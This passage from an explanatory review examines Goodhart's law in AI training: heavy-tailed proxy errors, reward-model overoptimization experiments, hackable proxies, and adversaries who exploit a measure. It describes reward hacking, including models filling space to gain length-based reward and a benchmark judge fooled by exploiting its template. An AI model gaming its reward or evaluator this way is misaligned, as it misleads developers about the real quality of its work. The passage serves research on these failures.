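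The other form is a *change of regime*, where a different process takes over beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relation between height and wind speed, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A person could know the relation within that layer perfectly and still be wrong about what happens above it.

In the model insufficiency example, the data from ordinary cases already curve slightly, and a careful enough observer could notice this and predict the decline. Data from below the boundary layer contain no such sign. Someone who pursues a metric half-heartedly usually stays within the familiar range, so they could get some warning of model insufficiency but little or none of a change of regime. The 1-in-1,000 example falls in between. The proxy is exact for every sound option and off by 15 for a bad one, so the relation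 changes abruptly, but a weak searcher occasionally crosses the boundary by chance.

### Light and heavy tails

Real proxies have errors of many sizes, so a more general analysis has to consider how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. Normally distributed errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that they become rare very fast. An error above six standard deviations occurs about once in a billion cases. With a *heavy-tailed* error, large values are much more common. For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer, no matter how large it already is.

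The error's tail affects how a very high score comes about. When goal and error are both standard normal, a score of 6 could come from a goal of 3 and an error of 3, or from a goal of 0 and an error of 6. The even split is about 8,000 times as likely, so the top scorers tend to be high on both. If the error has the 1/x³ tail instead, an even split becomes the less likely way to reach a very high score. For a score of 20, it would take a goal of about 10, and the chance of a goal above 10 is less than 1 in 10²³, while the chance of an error above 20 is 1 in 8,000. Almost every option that scores 20 is therefore an ordinary one with a very large error.

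El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results for several combinations of tails, assuming that error and goal are independent. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the borderline between light and heavy tails, the expected goal rises as selection strengthens and then stays flat. If the error instead follows a power law, like the 1/x³ example, the expected goal rises, falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. But if the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top, because an extreme score then usually reflects an extreme goal. They also tried a log-normal error, which has a heavy tail, but lighter than a power law's. Their numerical results suggested that the expected goal rises, falls and then rises again to a higher level than before,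 but they could not prove this and had doubts about the reliability of the computation.

As long as error and goal are independent, selecting for a high score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because a better option needs a smaller error to reach any given score. Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of selection, so selecting too strongly can lose earlier gains. The result can be worse than with no optimization, as in the 1-in-1,000 example, only if the largest errors tend to occur on bad options.

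In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Extreme scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection increases. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal can't be negative, and large errors occur with small values of the goal. Selection then drives the goal toward zero, *faster* when the error has a lighter tail. So when errors depend on the goal, the weight of the tail doesn't reliably indicate danger.

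El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors follow a power law, even mild selection can become counterproductive despite a strong correlation between proxy and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, they put the safe limit at about the top half of the options. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. But the limit is very different for other kinds of error. At a correlation of 0.995, their rule for power-law errors limits selection to roughly the top tenth, while their rule for normal errors allows selection beyond one in 10²¹. Because the same correlation can occur with either kind of error, testing a proxy on ordinary cases doesn't reveal how much selection it can withstand.

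El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually changed what its user liked. The proxy was the user's predicted satisfaction, and the prediction's only error was underestimating how easily the recommendations would shift the user's taste. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The best version had a true value of 56,539, while the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems because the model is very simple, but it shows that heavy-tailed error can arise from a feedback loop without being assumed at the start.

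### The tails of actual reward models

Heavy tails also make KL divergence an unreliable measure of optimization strength. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a model's proxy scores have a heavy tail, an altered version of the model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

To illustrate the proof with the 1/x³ tail, suppose a model produces an output scoring above 1,000 only once in a billion times, and someone alters it to do so 1 percent of the time. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, less than the divergence from choosing the better of two random answers. Raising the chance of a score above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the high scores are due to error, the altered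 model may be no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the optimization only has to be useless, not harmful, to meet their definition.

They prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, optimization can instead raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

To find out which situation developers face, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and had Starling score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on chat text looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

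Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme end of a distribution, so Kwa and colleagues also used an attack algorithm to search for text that Starling would score too highly. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for the chat model's own text. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that training it to do so 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of over 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by only roughly 0.02. In the heavy-tailed case, a small divergence would produce an enormous gain.

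This is moderately good news, but only about two reward models from several years ago. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger search might have found worse ones. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future reward signals could have heavier tails, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

The larger problem is that light tails guarantee good results only if error is independent of quality, and it probably isn't. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the proxy is exact for every option whose quality is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the proxy has light-tailed noise but is correct on average at every level of quality. Even so, very high proxy scores come almost entirely from options inside the range, and the expected quality of the selected options never rises above 1, however strong the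 selection.

Earlier experiments found that true quality fell when researchers optimized language models hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains how this could happen with light-tailed scores. For example, an invented source might raise an answer's score while making the answer worse. They leave open the possibility that the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

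### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, other things equal, but every feature uses limited resources and has a lowest possible value. The machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

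They prove that if this process settles at some state, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum there. Suppose the machine had stopped with some unmentioned feature still above its minimum. It could lower that feature slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and use them to raise a feature in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the machine had not finished optimizing.

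In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four compete for users' limited attention. Whichever two the designers included in the proxy, true utility eventually fell below its starting level. In a simpler case, a person divides 10 hours between walking and seeing friends. As the weight she gives walking approaches 1, her time with friends approaches zero.

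But minimizing a feature isn't necessarily bad. Neth gives a case where two features x and y can sum to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximizing the proxy cuts x to its minimum, which is also the best possible outcome because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x.

To rule out such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. Roughly, for any level of true utility, continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually either exhaust the available resources or push true utility below that level. This condition does not take into account the features' lower limits. If it holds, optimizing an incomplete proxy can reduce true utility by any amount, provided that some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

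Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because the features may not be able to fall very far, in which case optimizing the proxy might leave everyone better off. Neth also considers it too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, so maximizing the proxy never gives the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

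Neth's main example shows how the two conditions differ. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. If the proxy is x alone, maximizing it reduces y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25 (2^0 = 1 and 2^4.25 ≈ 19), so true utility is about 4.25.

Minimal Balance holds here from any starting point, because the best state has plenty of both features. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. Complete optimization of the bad proxy brings true utility to about 4.25, which is worse than staying at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but better than staying at (2, 2), where it is 4.

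The route to the end point matters too. Suppose the optimizer starts at (3, 3), uses spare resources first, and then takes only as much from y as it needs.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Raising x from 3 to 4 leaves true utility unchanged overall, but the last quarter-unit increase in x lowers it by 1.75 units. Someone who stopped at x = 4 would find the proxy harmless, or helpful if they stopped earlier. Neth's conditions also allow a more wasteful optimizer that cuts y at once, in which case true utility falls from the start.

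The theorem also doesn't specify how fast a system reaches the corner. It applies equally to a system that gets there in an hour and one that takes a thousand years, so it can't show that AI systems are further along than people.

The model also fits some proxies better than others. It fits a step count well, because a step count leaves out friendship altogether, and walking and friendship compete for the same hours. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so its mistakes may lie in how it weighs the parts of that answer. It does leave out some things that matter, such as whether a claim that sounds right is true, but optimization will reduce those things only if they trade off against the score.

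### How good a proxy would have to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates when a proxy can avoid these problems, so that optimizing it never works against the goal. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the paper calls a proxy *hackable* if, for at least one pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the goal.

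In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would value more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable provided that the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't, because no plan then gets a higher proxy reward than another while doing worse by the owner's standard.

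That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, while the owner would score them 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal is indifferent between all policies. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

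By contrast, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the goal but still ranks some policies above others. People usually consider few options, which gives a flawed proxy fewer chances to rank two of them in the wrong order. However, the proxy someone happens to use isn't guaranteed to be unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is undervaluing some excellent policy that no optimizer would find. They stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Their result shows that almost no proxy is safe under *every* possible form of optimization, which is a much weaker claim than saying that most proxies fail under strong optimization.

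Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, connect failure more directly to capability. They study agents that pursue a fixed objective defined purely by outcomes, and give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic results with virtually any such objective, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Their example is a hypothetical coding agent at a company that runs a power grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, and it would need considerable skill to do serious damage.

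Marklund and colleagues measure how good an objective is by how many bits of information it contains about what the designer wants. They conclude that an objective safe enough for a very capable agent would need an impractically large number of bits. AI systems may have better proxies than people do, and a better reward model could withstand more pressure than a step count, but on their account, improving it would not make unlimited pressure safe. Their proof assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly, which real systems only approximate.

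*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no trained model fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model capacity are limited, and that these shortfalls are a further source of divergence from what developers intended. Drawing on the tail results, the paper concludes that developers can't tell in advance where the proxy will fail and should therefore put a principled limit on optimization. It also argues that the harmful kind of failure is plausibly the default. The theorems don't establish this, because they cover particular distributions and don't show how common each one is in practice.

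Their point about the breaking point is stronger. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the peak in quality at around 50 options is easy to calculate only because the example specifies how common the bad options are and how the proxy scores them. Someone who saw only the scores would see the average rise from 1.6 to 3.2, then to 7.5 and 10.0, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. Checking the true quality of some of the winners would reveal the decline, but probably only after it had begun.

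## What happened when language models were pushed harder against a proxy

Developers can track a proxy's score throughout optimization, but they rarely track true quality as well, because measuring it is expensive. To study the effect of optimization strength, researchers have to optimize against one proxy with increasing force and measure true quality separately at each level. True quality may level off while the proxy keeps rising. It may fall from a peak but stay above its starting level, in which case optimization went too far but still improved the model. Or it may fall below its starting level, in which case optimization made the model worse.

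### A model in place of people

Researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but they had rarely measured it carefully, because tracing a whole curve takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They treated its score, which they called the *gold* score, as true quality.

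Gao and colleagues then used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimization increased.

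One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic like this, and a trend appears only in the average over many questions.

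### The shape of the curves

The average gold score first rose and then fell from a peak, and it followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The part with a is a steady gain from optimizing, and the part with b is a loss that eventually outgrows it.

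For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the d at the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. It returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the d at the peak and therefore about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

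The table applies the best-of-n formula to two imaginary proxies. The values of a and b are made up (a is 1 for both), but the numbers of candidates cover the range Gao and colleagues tested. One unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence in nats | Gold score if b = 0.3 | Gold score if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
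| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

With b = 0.3, the gold score peaks at about 43 candidates and falls back to the original model's level at about 180,000. With b = 0.2, it peaks at about 1,400 candidates and would take some 200 billion to fall back to that level. So if the formula holds, best-of-n sampling with a reasonably good proxy can waste a lot of computing power, but it can hardly make results worse on average than the original model's.

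Reinforcement learning can reach that point much more easily. In these experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would be back at its starting level after about 2,700 if the formula and the growth rate both held that far. Sustained damage therefore depends more on how long optimization continues than on how many options are searched, at least when the search is a single round of sampling.

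Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In this setting, that is evidence against a strong version of the claim that weak optimization is a poor guide to strong optimization. But making the forecast required the gold score at each level as well as the proxy score, and someone watching a step count has no equivalent of the gold score.

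The fall from a peak also helps identify the kind of failure, because the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score if the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. As optimization proceeds, the language model writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better there, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also suggest that b represents the extremal part of the failure and that part of the shortfall in a represents the regressional part, though they did not test that division separately.

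### A better proxy can matter more than a gentler push

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were little better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model preferred.

In the table, someone who picks the best of 60,000 answers with the better proxy gets a gold score of 1.16, even though this is past the point where the gold score peaks. Someone who picks the best of 10 with the worse proxy gets only 0.76. So the conclusion that human cases understate the problem depends heavily on the assumption that human and AI proxies are about equally good.

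A proxy's accuracy at predicting unseen comparisons may help predict how much optimization it can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that equally accurate proxies were about equally robust to optimization, whether their accuracy came from model size or training data. The theory of tails does not guarantee this, but these proxies all had the same architecture and source of labels, which may have made their errors unusually alike.

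### Why KL divergence cannot rank the methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimization. This fits OpenAI's warning that a nat of KL divergence does not always represent the same amount of optimization.

Some changes to a model raise the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. If training made a model begin half its answers with "Certainly", the divergence would rise even if neither score changed. Conversely, a well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

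The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach a given gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher. So reinforcement learning, which people would usually consider the more powerful optimizer, was not simply the more harmful one.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the idea that a model's distance from its starting point measures the danger. The danger depends on whether the model moves toward the proxy's mistakes. In the example, a model gives one of three answers with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. Raising the probability of the first answer to 0.7 and splitting the rest equally produces a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, but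 the amount by which the proxy overrates the model falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the probability of the second answer to 0.4 and taking the difference from the third produces a divergence of only 0.013 nats, but the overrating rises from 0.33 to 0.4.

KL is useful for tracking one method on one task, as the smooth curves show. But having moved further in KL is not enough evidence that one system optimizes harder than another, and comparing a training run with a person would be even more difficult.

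### Larger models did not diverge more

Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. A second proxy, 250 times as large as the first, gave similar results. This suggests that capability and optimization strength are different, because if they were the same, the larger model should have exploited the proxy faster.

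So a more capable model did not diverge more in that setting. Gao and colleagues infer that the larger model applied no more optimization power to the proxy, even though it was better at the task. But they tested only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than those of 2026. They thought neither model could deliberately manipulate its scorer, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

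A smooth trend between two model sizes can't rule out an abrupt change at a third. Gao and colleagues cite a paper from the same year by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* studied a varied set of reinforcement learning environments and found phase transitions in some of them, where behaviour changes suddenly as capability rises instead of getting a little worse with each increase. Weaker systems would show little or no warning of such a change. Because only some environments had these transitions, neither the smooth pattern nor the abrupt one is general.

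### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using *direct preference optimization* or related methods. For each pair of answers, training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model. This leaves no separate score to exploit, but it does not necessarily prevent overoptimization.

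Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven settings that allowed different amounts of KL divergence. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one written by a person.

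Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the looser settings, models often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. One method was less prone to overoptimization than the others and showed little or none with the largest model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d like their best-of-n formula, so the data don't show which of the two is right.

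Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine how a model should behave. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The best fit is to make those two answers equally likely. A model can do that by giving each of them half the time, or by almost never giving either and nearly always giving the third answer, which appears in no comparison. Both models fit the data equally well. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences absent from the training data.

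The comparisons contain no information about the third answer, whereas people usually picture a proxy failing by giving a bad answer too high a score. Further training can therefore lead a model away from what people want without any visible mistake on the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that, after allowing for model size, how accurately a model predicted the preferred answer had little or no relation to how good its summaries were. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing from that accuracy about when to stop training.

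Model size had a different effect in direct methods than in the earlier experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues could enlarge the language model without changing the proxy. In direct methods, the language model also serves as the reward model, so enlarging it may improve the proxy too. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization.

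### How far a given amount of data can take a model

A developer who has collected a fixed number of comparisons needs to know how much optimization they can support. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the average gain in true quality is at most

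σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL budget and the number of comparisons each set a limit. With a small KL budget, the optimizer can't move far enough to favour the best answers strongly. With few comparisons, there is too little data to identify the best answers. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing in the data distinguishes among the rest, so no method can expect to do better than finding the best relevant answer among those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which is why adding data helps so slowly.

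If every answer is relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 limit it to about 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37 percent. Any KL budget beyond about 7 nats is useless with the smaller dataset, as is any beyond about 13 nats with the larger one. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant, those thresholds fall to about 2.6 and 8.7 nats.

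To test the prediction about data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest gold score it reached. With accurate labels, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in those peaks, though the plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the square root of the logarithm explained around 95 percent.

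Their law describes the height of the peak but not how far performance falls after it, and in the theory performance need not fall at all. For one part of the proof, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that gives every answer its expected true quality, given the comparisons. Whatever an optimizer then chooses, the expected true score equals the expected proxy score, so raising one can't lower the other. With a proxy like that, too little data would make performance level off. Performance falls only if the proxy scores some answers higher than the comparisons justify, as trained reward models seem to do. This matters for the argument about strength, because unlimited pressure on a well-calibrated proxy would waste effort but do no harm.

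### Training, selecting and prompting

Developers can also optimize a system by rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question. Wahi compares this with training and with selecting among answers, using a calculation with five possible outputs instead of a real language model. Each output has a true score and a proxy score between 0 and 1, and the original model's average true score is 0.31.

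In one version, the proxy overrates two poor outputs that the original model seldom gives. Best-of-n sampling raises the true score to a peak of 0.68 with 8 candidates. The score falls to 0.29 with 100 candidates, below where it started, and approaches 0.10 as more are added. Under an idealized form of training, the true score rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried, still above the original model's score. With the stand-in for prompting, it ends at 0.60 because the limited range of adjustments can't make the model always give the output with the highest proxy score.

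In the other version, the proxy overrates a worthless output that the model already gives half the time. The true score no longer rises before it falls under selection or training. Keeping whichever of two answers the proxy scores higher cuts the true score from 0.31 to 0.18, and prompting cuts it to 0.04. Unlike the first proxy, which became dangerous when pushed hard, this one does harm under the lightest pressure, and a person who used it half-heartedly would notice.

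Wahi chose the numbers, so none of this shows how common either situation is. The one example from a working system is a prompt change that raised the proxy, an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations, from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt had adopted the vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was the goal, stayed level. Anybody could read the prompt change in full.

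### When the gold standard is wrong

In most of these experiments, the measure of true quality was itself a model, so its scores could differ from human judgment. For the riddle about the sponge, Gao and colleagues' gold model gave the best of 30,000 answers, a description of a pothole, a score of 0.55. It gave the best of 10, "A sponge", only 0.48. Most people would say that the pothole answer missed the point of the riddle.

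A gold model can measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model itself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want. Human labellers can miss flaws, and in an earlier experiment a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, such as overrating confident prose, optimization can exploit it without lowering the gold score. These experiments are therefore more likely to understate than exaggerate the divergence from what people want. Rafailov and colleagues have the same problem with GPT-4 as a judge, as do Aouad and colleagues with their much larger gold model.

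Questions with known answers avoid the problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. On 320 new questions, its accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7 percent. They counted a missing answer as wrong, and the share of responses with a properly stated answer had dropped from 90 to 11 percent. On the 35 or so questions that the trained model did answer, it was right about two-thirds of the time.

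Much of the collapse may have occurred because responses were cut off before the model reached its answer. The model had to put its answer on the last line, but the experiment limited responses to 256 tokens. The reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so the model filled the space. The proxy still caused this failure, but the failure is little evidence of whether the model had become worse at law. Sahoo and Shenk ran the experiment only once, so they can't say how much the result would vary.

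The KL divergence reported for the early damage is probably an average per token. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent after 15 training steps to 33 percent after 45, when the reported divergence was only 0.007 nats. If that figure were for whole responses, accuracy could have changed by at most about 6 percentage points, by an inequality that Wahi also uses. As a per-token average over responses of 136 to 256 tokens, it would correspond to about 1 to 2 nats per response, which makes the drop much less surprising. Chance variation on so few questions may also account for some of the drop. KL figures from different papers may therefore not be in the same units, even when the papers use the same method.

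Accuracy showed no sign of an initial rise in this experiment, unlike the gold scores in the others. This is probably due more to the proxy than to the strength of the training, because no part of the reward depended on getting the law right, whereas a step count does rise when a person walks.

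## When the optimizer targets the flaws in the measure

In the reward-model experiments, optimization found a proxy's flaws by trial and error. An optimizer with information about how its scorer works can look for a flaw directly and may need only one try.

Suppose an answer has 20 features, each present or absent, and the scorer mistakenly gives its top mark to one useless combination. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Someone who tries them at random needs about 727,000 tries for an even chance of hitting the useless one. If the score rises a little with each feature that matches the useless combination, an optimizer can change one feature at a time and keep every change that raises the score. It needs to score at most 21 answers, the starting one and one for each feature. A person who has read the scorer's code and seen the mistake can submit the useless answer on the first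 try.

They all reach the same one-in-a-million answer, which is about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Counting the options searched gives a similar figure for the random search, but only about 4 bits for the gradual search and zero for the person who read the code. So the count can badly understate the strength of an optimizer that can model its scorer.

If the scorer gave no credit for coming close, changing features one at a time would reveal nothing, and only the person who had read the code would find the flaw quickly. A proxy can therefore work well under ordinary training and then fail as soon as somebody uses it to score an agent that can inspect it.

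*Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an extreme case of a targeted attack on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. Zheng and colleagues entered a "null model" that gives the same response to every question. It scored 86.5 percent because they had exploited the judge's template. The null model answered none of the questions, so its score reflected only the flaw in the judge.

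Knowing how the scorer works also weakens the protection that people get from considering few options. Anyone who knows that a step counter senses movement can immediately think of shaking it. The Chicago teachers who changed their pupils' answers knew that the district counted correct answers, so they did not have to search through thousands of teaching methods.

### Who the adversary is

Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever chooses and applies the proxy the *regulator*. Adversarial Goodhart also involves an *agent*, who knows about the proxy and has different aims from the regulator. The cases they describe differ mainly in where the agent's aims come from.

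In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent's goal differs from the regulator's from the start. The main example is named after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort what it monitors. In the simplest model, the regulator's score for an option is its true value plus an error X. The agent ranks options by its own goal multiplied by X.

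To see why multiplying helps the agent, suppose a city funds the 25 proposals with the highest scores, and a proposal's score is its true value plus a bonus for polished presentation. A cement supplier wants the city to fund projects that use cement. There are 100 proposals: 25 are polished and use cement, 25 are polished and don't, 25 are unpolished and use cement, and 25 are unpolished and don't. While helping to draw up a shortlist, the supplier removes the polished proposals without cement and the unpolished ones with it. Half of the shortlist still uses cement, so it looks fair, but every polished proposal on it now uses cement. If polish is worth more points than any difference in true value, all 25 grants will go to cement projects.

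The supplier discarded only half of the proposals, which is 1 bit of selection, and the city did the rest of the selecting. This illustrates Manheim and Garrabrant's point that even weak selection by an agent can hijack the regulator's own selection. The adversary was an outsider whom nobody paid to raise the score, and it needed to know only how the city would choose.

In a *cobra effect*, by contrast, the regulator creates the adversary by offering a reward. The agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's proxy. If the story is true, villagers had no use for dead cobras until the British offered a bounty. They then wanted as many dead cobras as possible, though they had no new reason to want fewer live ones. In the normal version of the effect, the agent finds a cause of the proxy that the regulator had ignored, such as breeding cobras.

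There is also a non-causal version, in which the agent selects by the proxy without changing what produces it. For example, hunters might catch only the snakes that were easiest to reach, far from any houses. Even if nobody bred cobras, the count of dead snakes would overstate how much safer people had become.

The same act can be a different kind of failure depending on who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant count altering grades as causal Goodhart only if the teacher is the regulator, and so spoils her own measure. A Chicago teacher who altered answers on the district's test was an agent responding to the district's incentives, so her case is a cobra effect.

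### Whether a trained model counts as an adversary

When developers train a language model against a reward model, the developers are the regulator. Unlike the cement supplier, the language model has no earlier aim that opposes theirs, so the old goal drops out of the formula for the cobra effect and only the proxy is left. The non-causal cobra effect is the closest match, because selecting by the proxy is enough to expose the proxy's errors.

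Training can find the errors in a scorer that an adversary would choose, even though nothing in the training process represents the fact that the scorer is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to compression. A scorer reduces everything people want from an answer to a single number, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a flawed scorer may give a valid proof and an invented argument equal marks. If the invented argument is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it.

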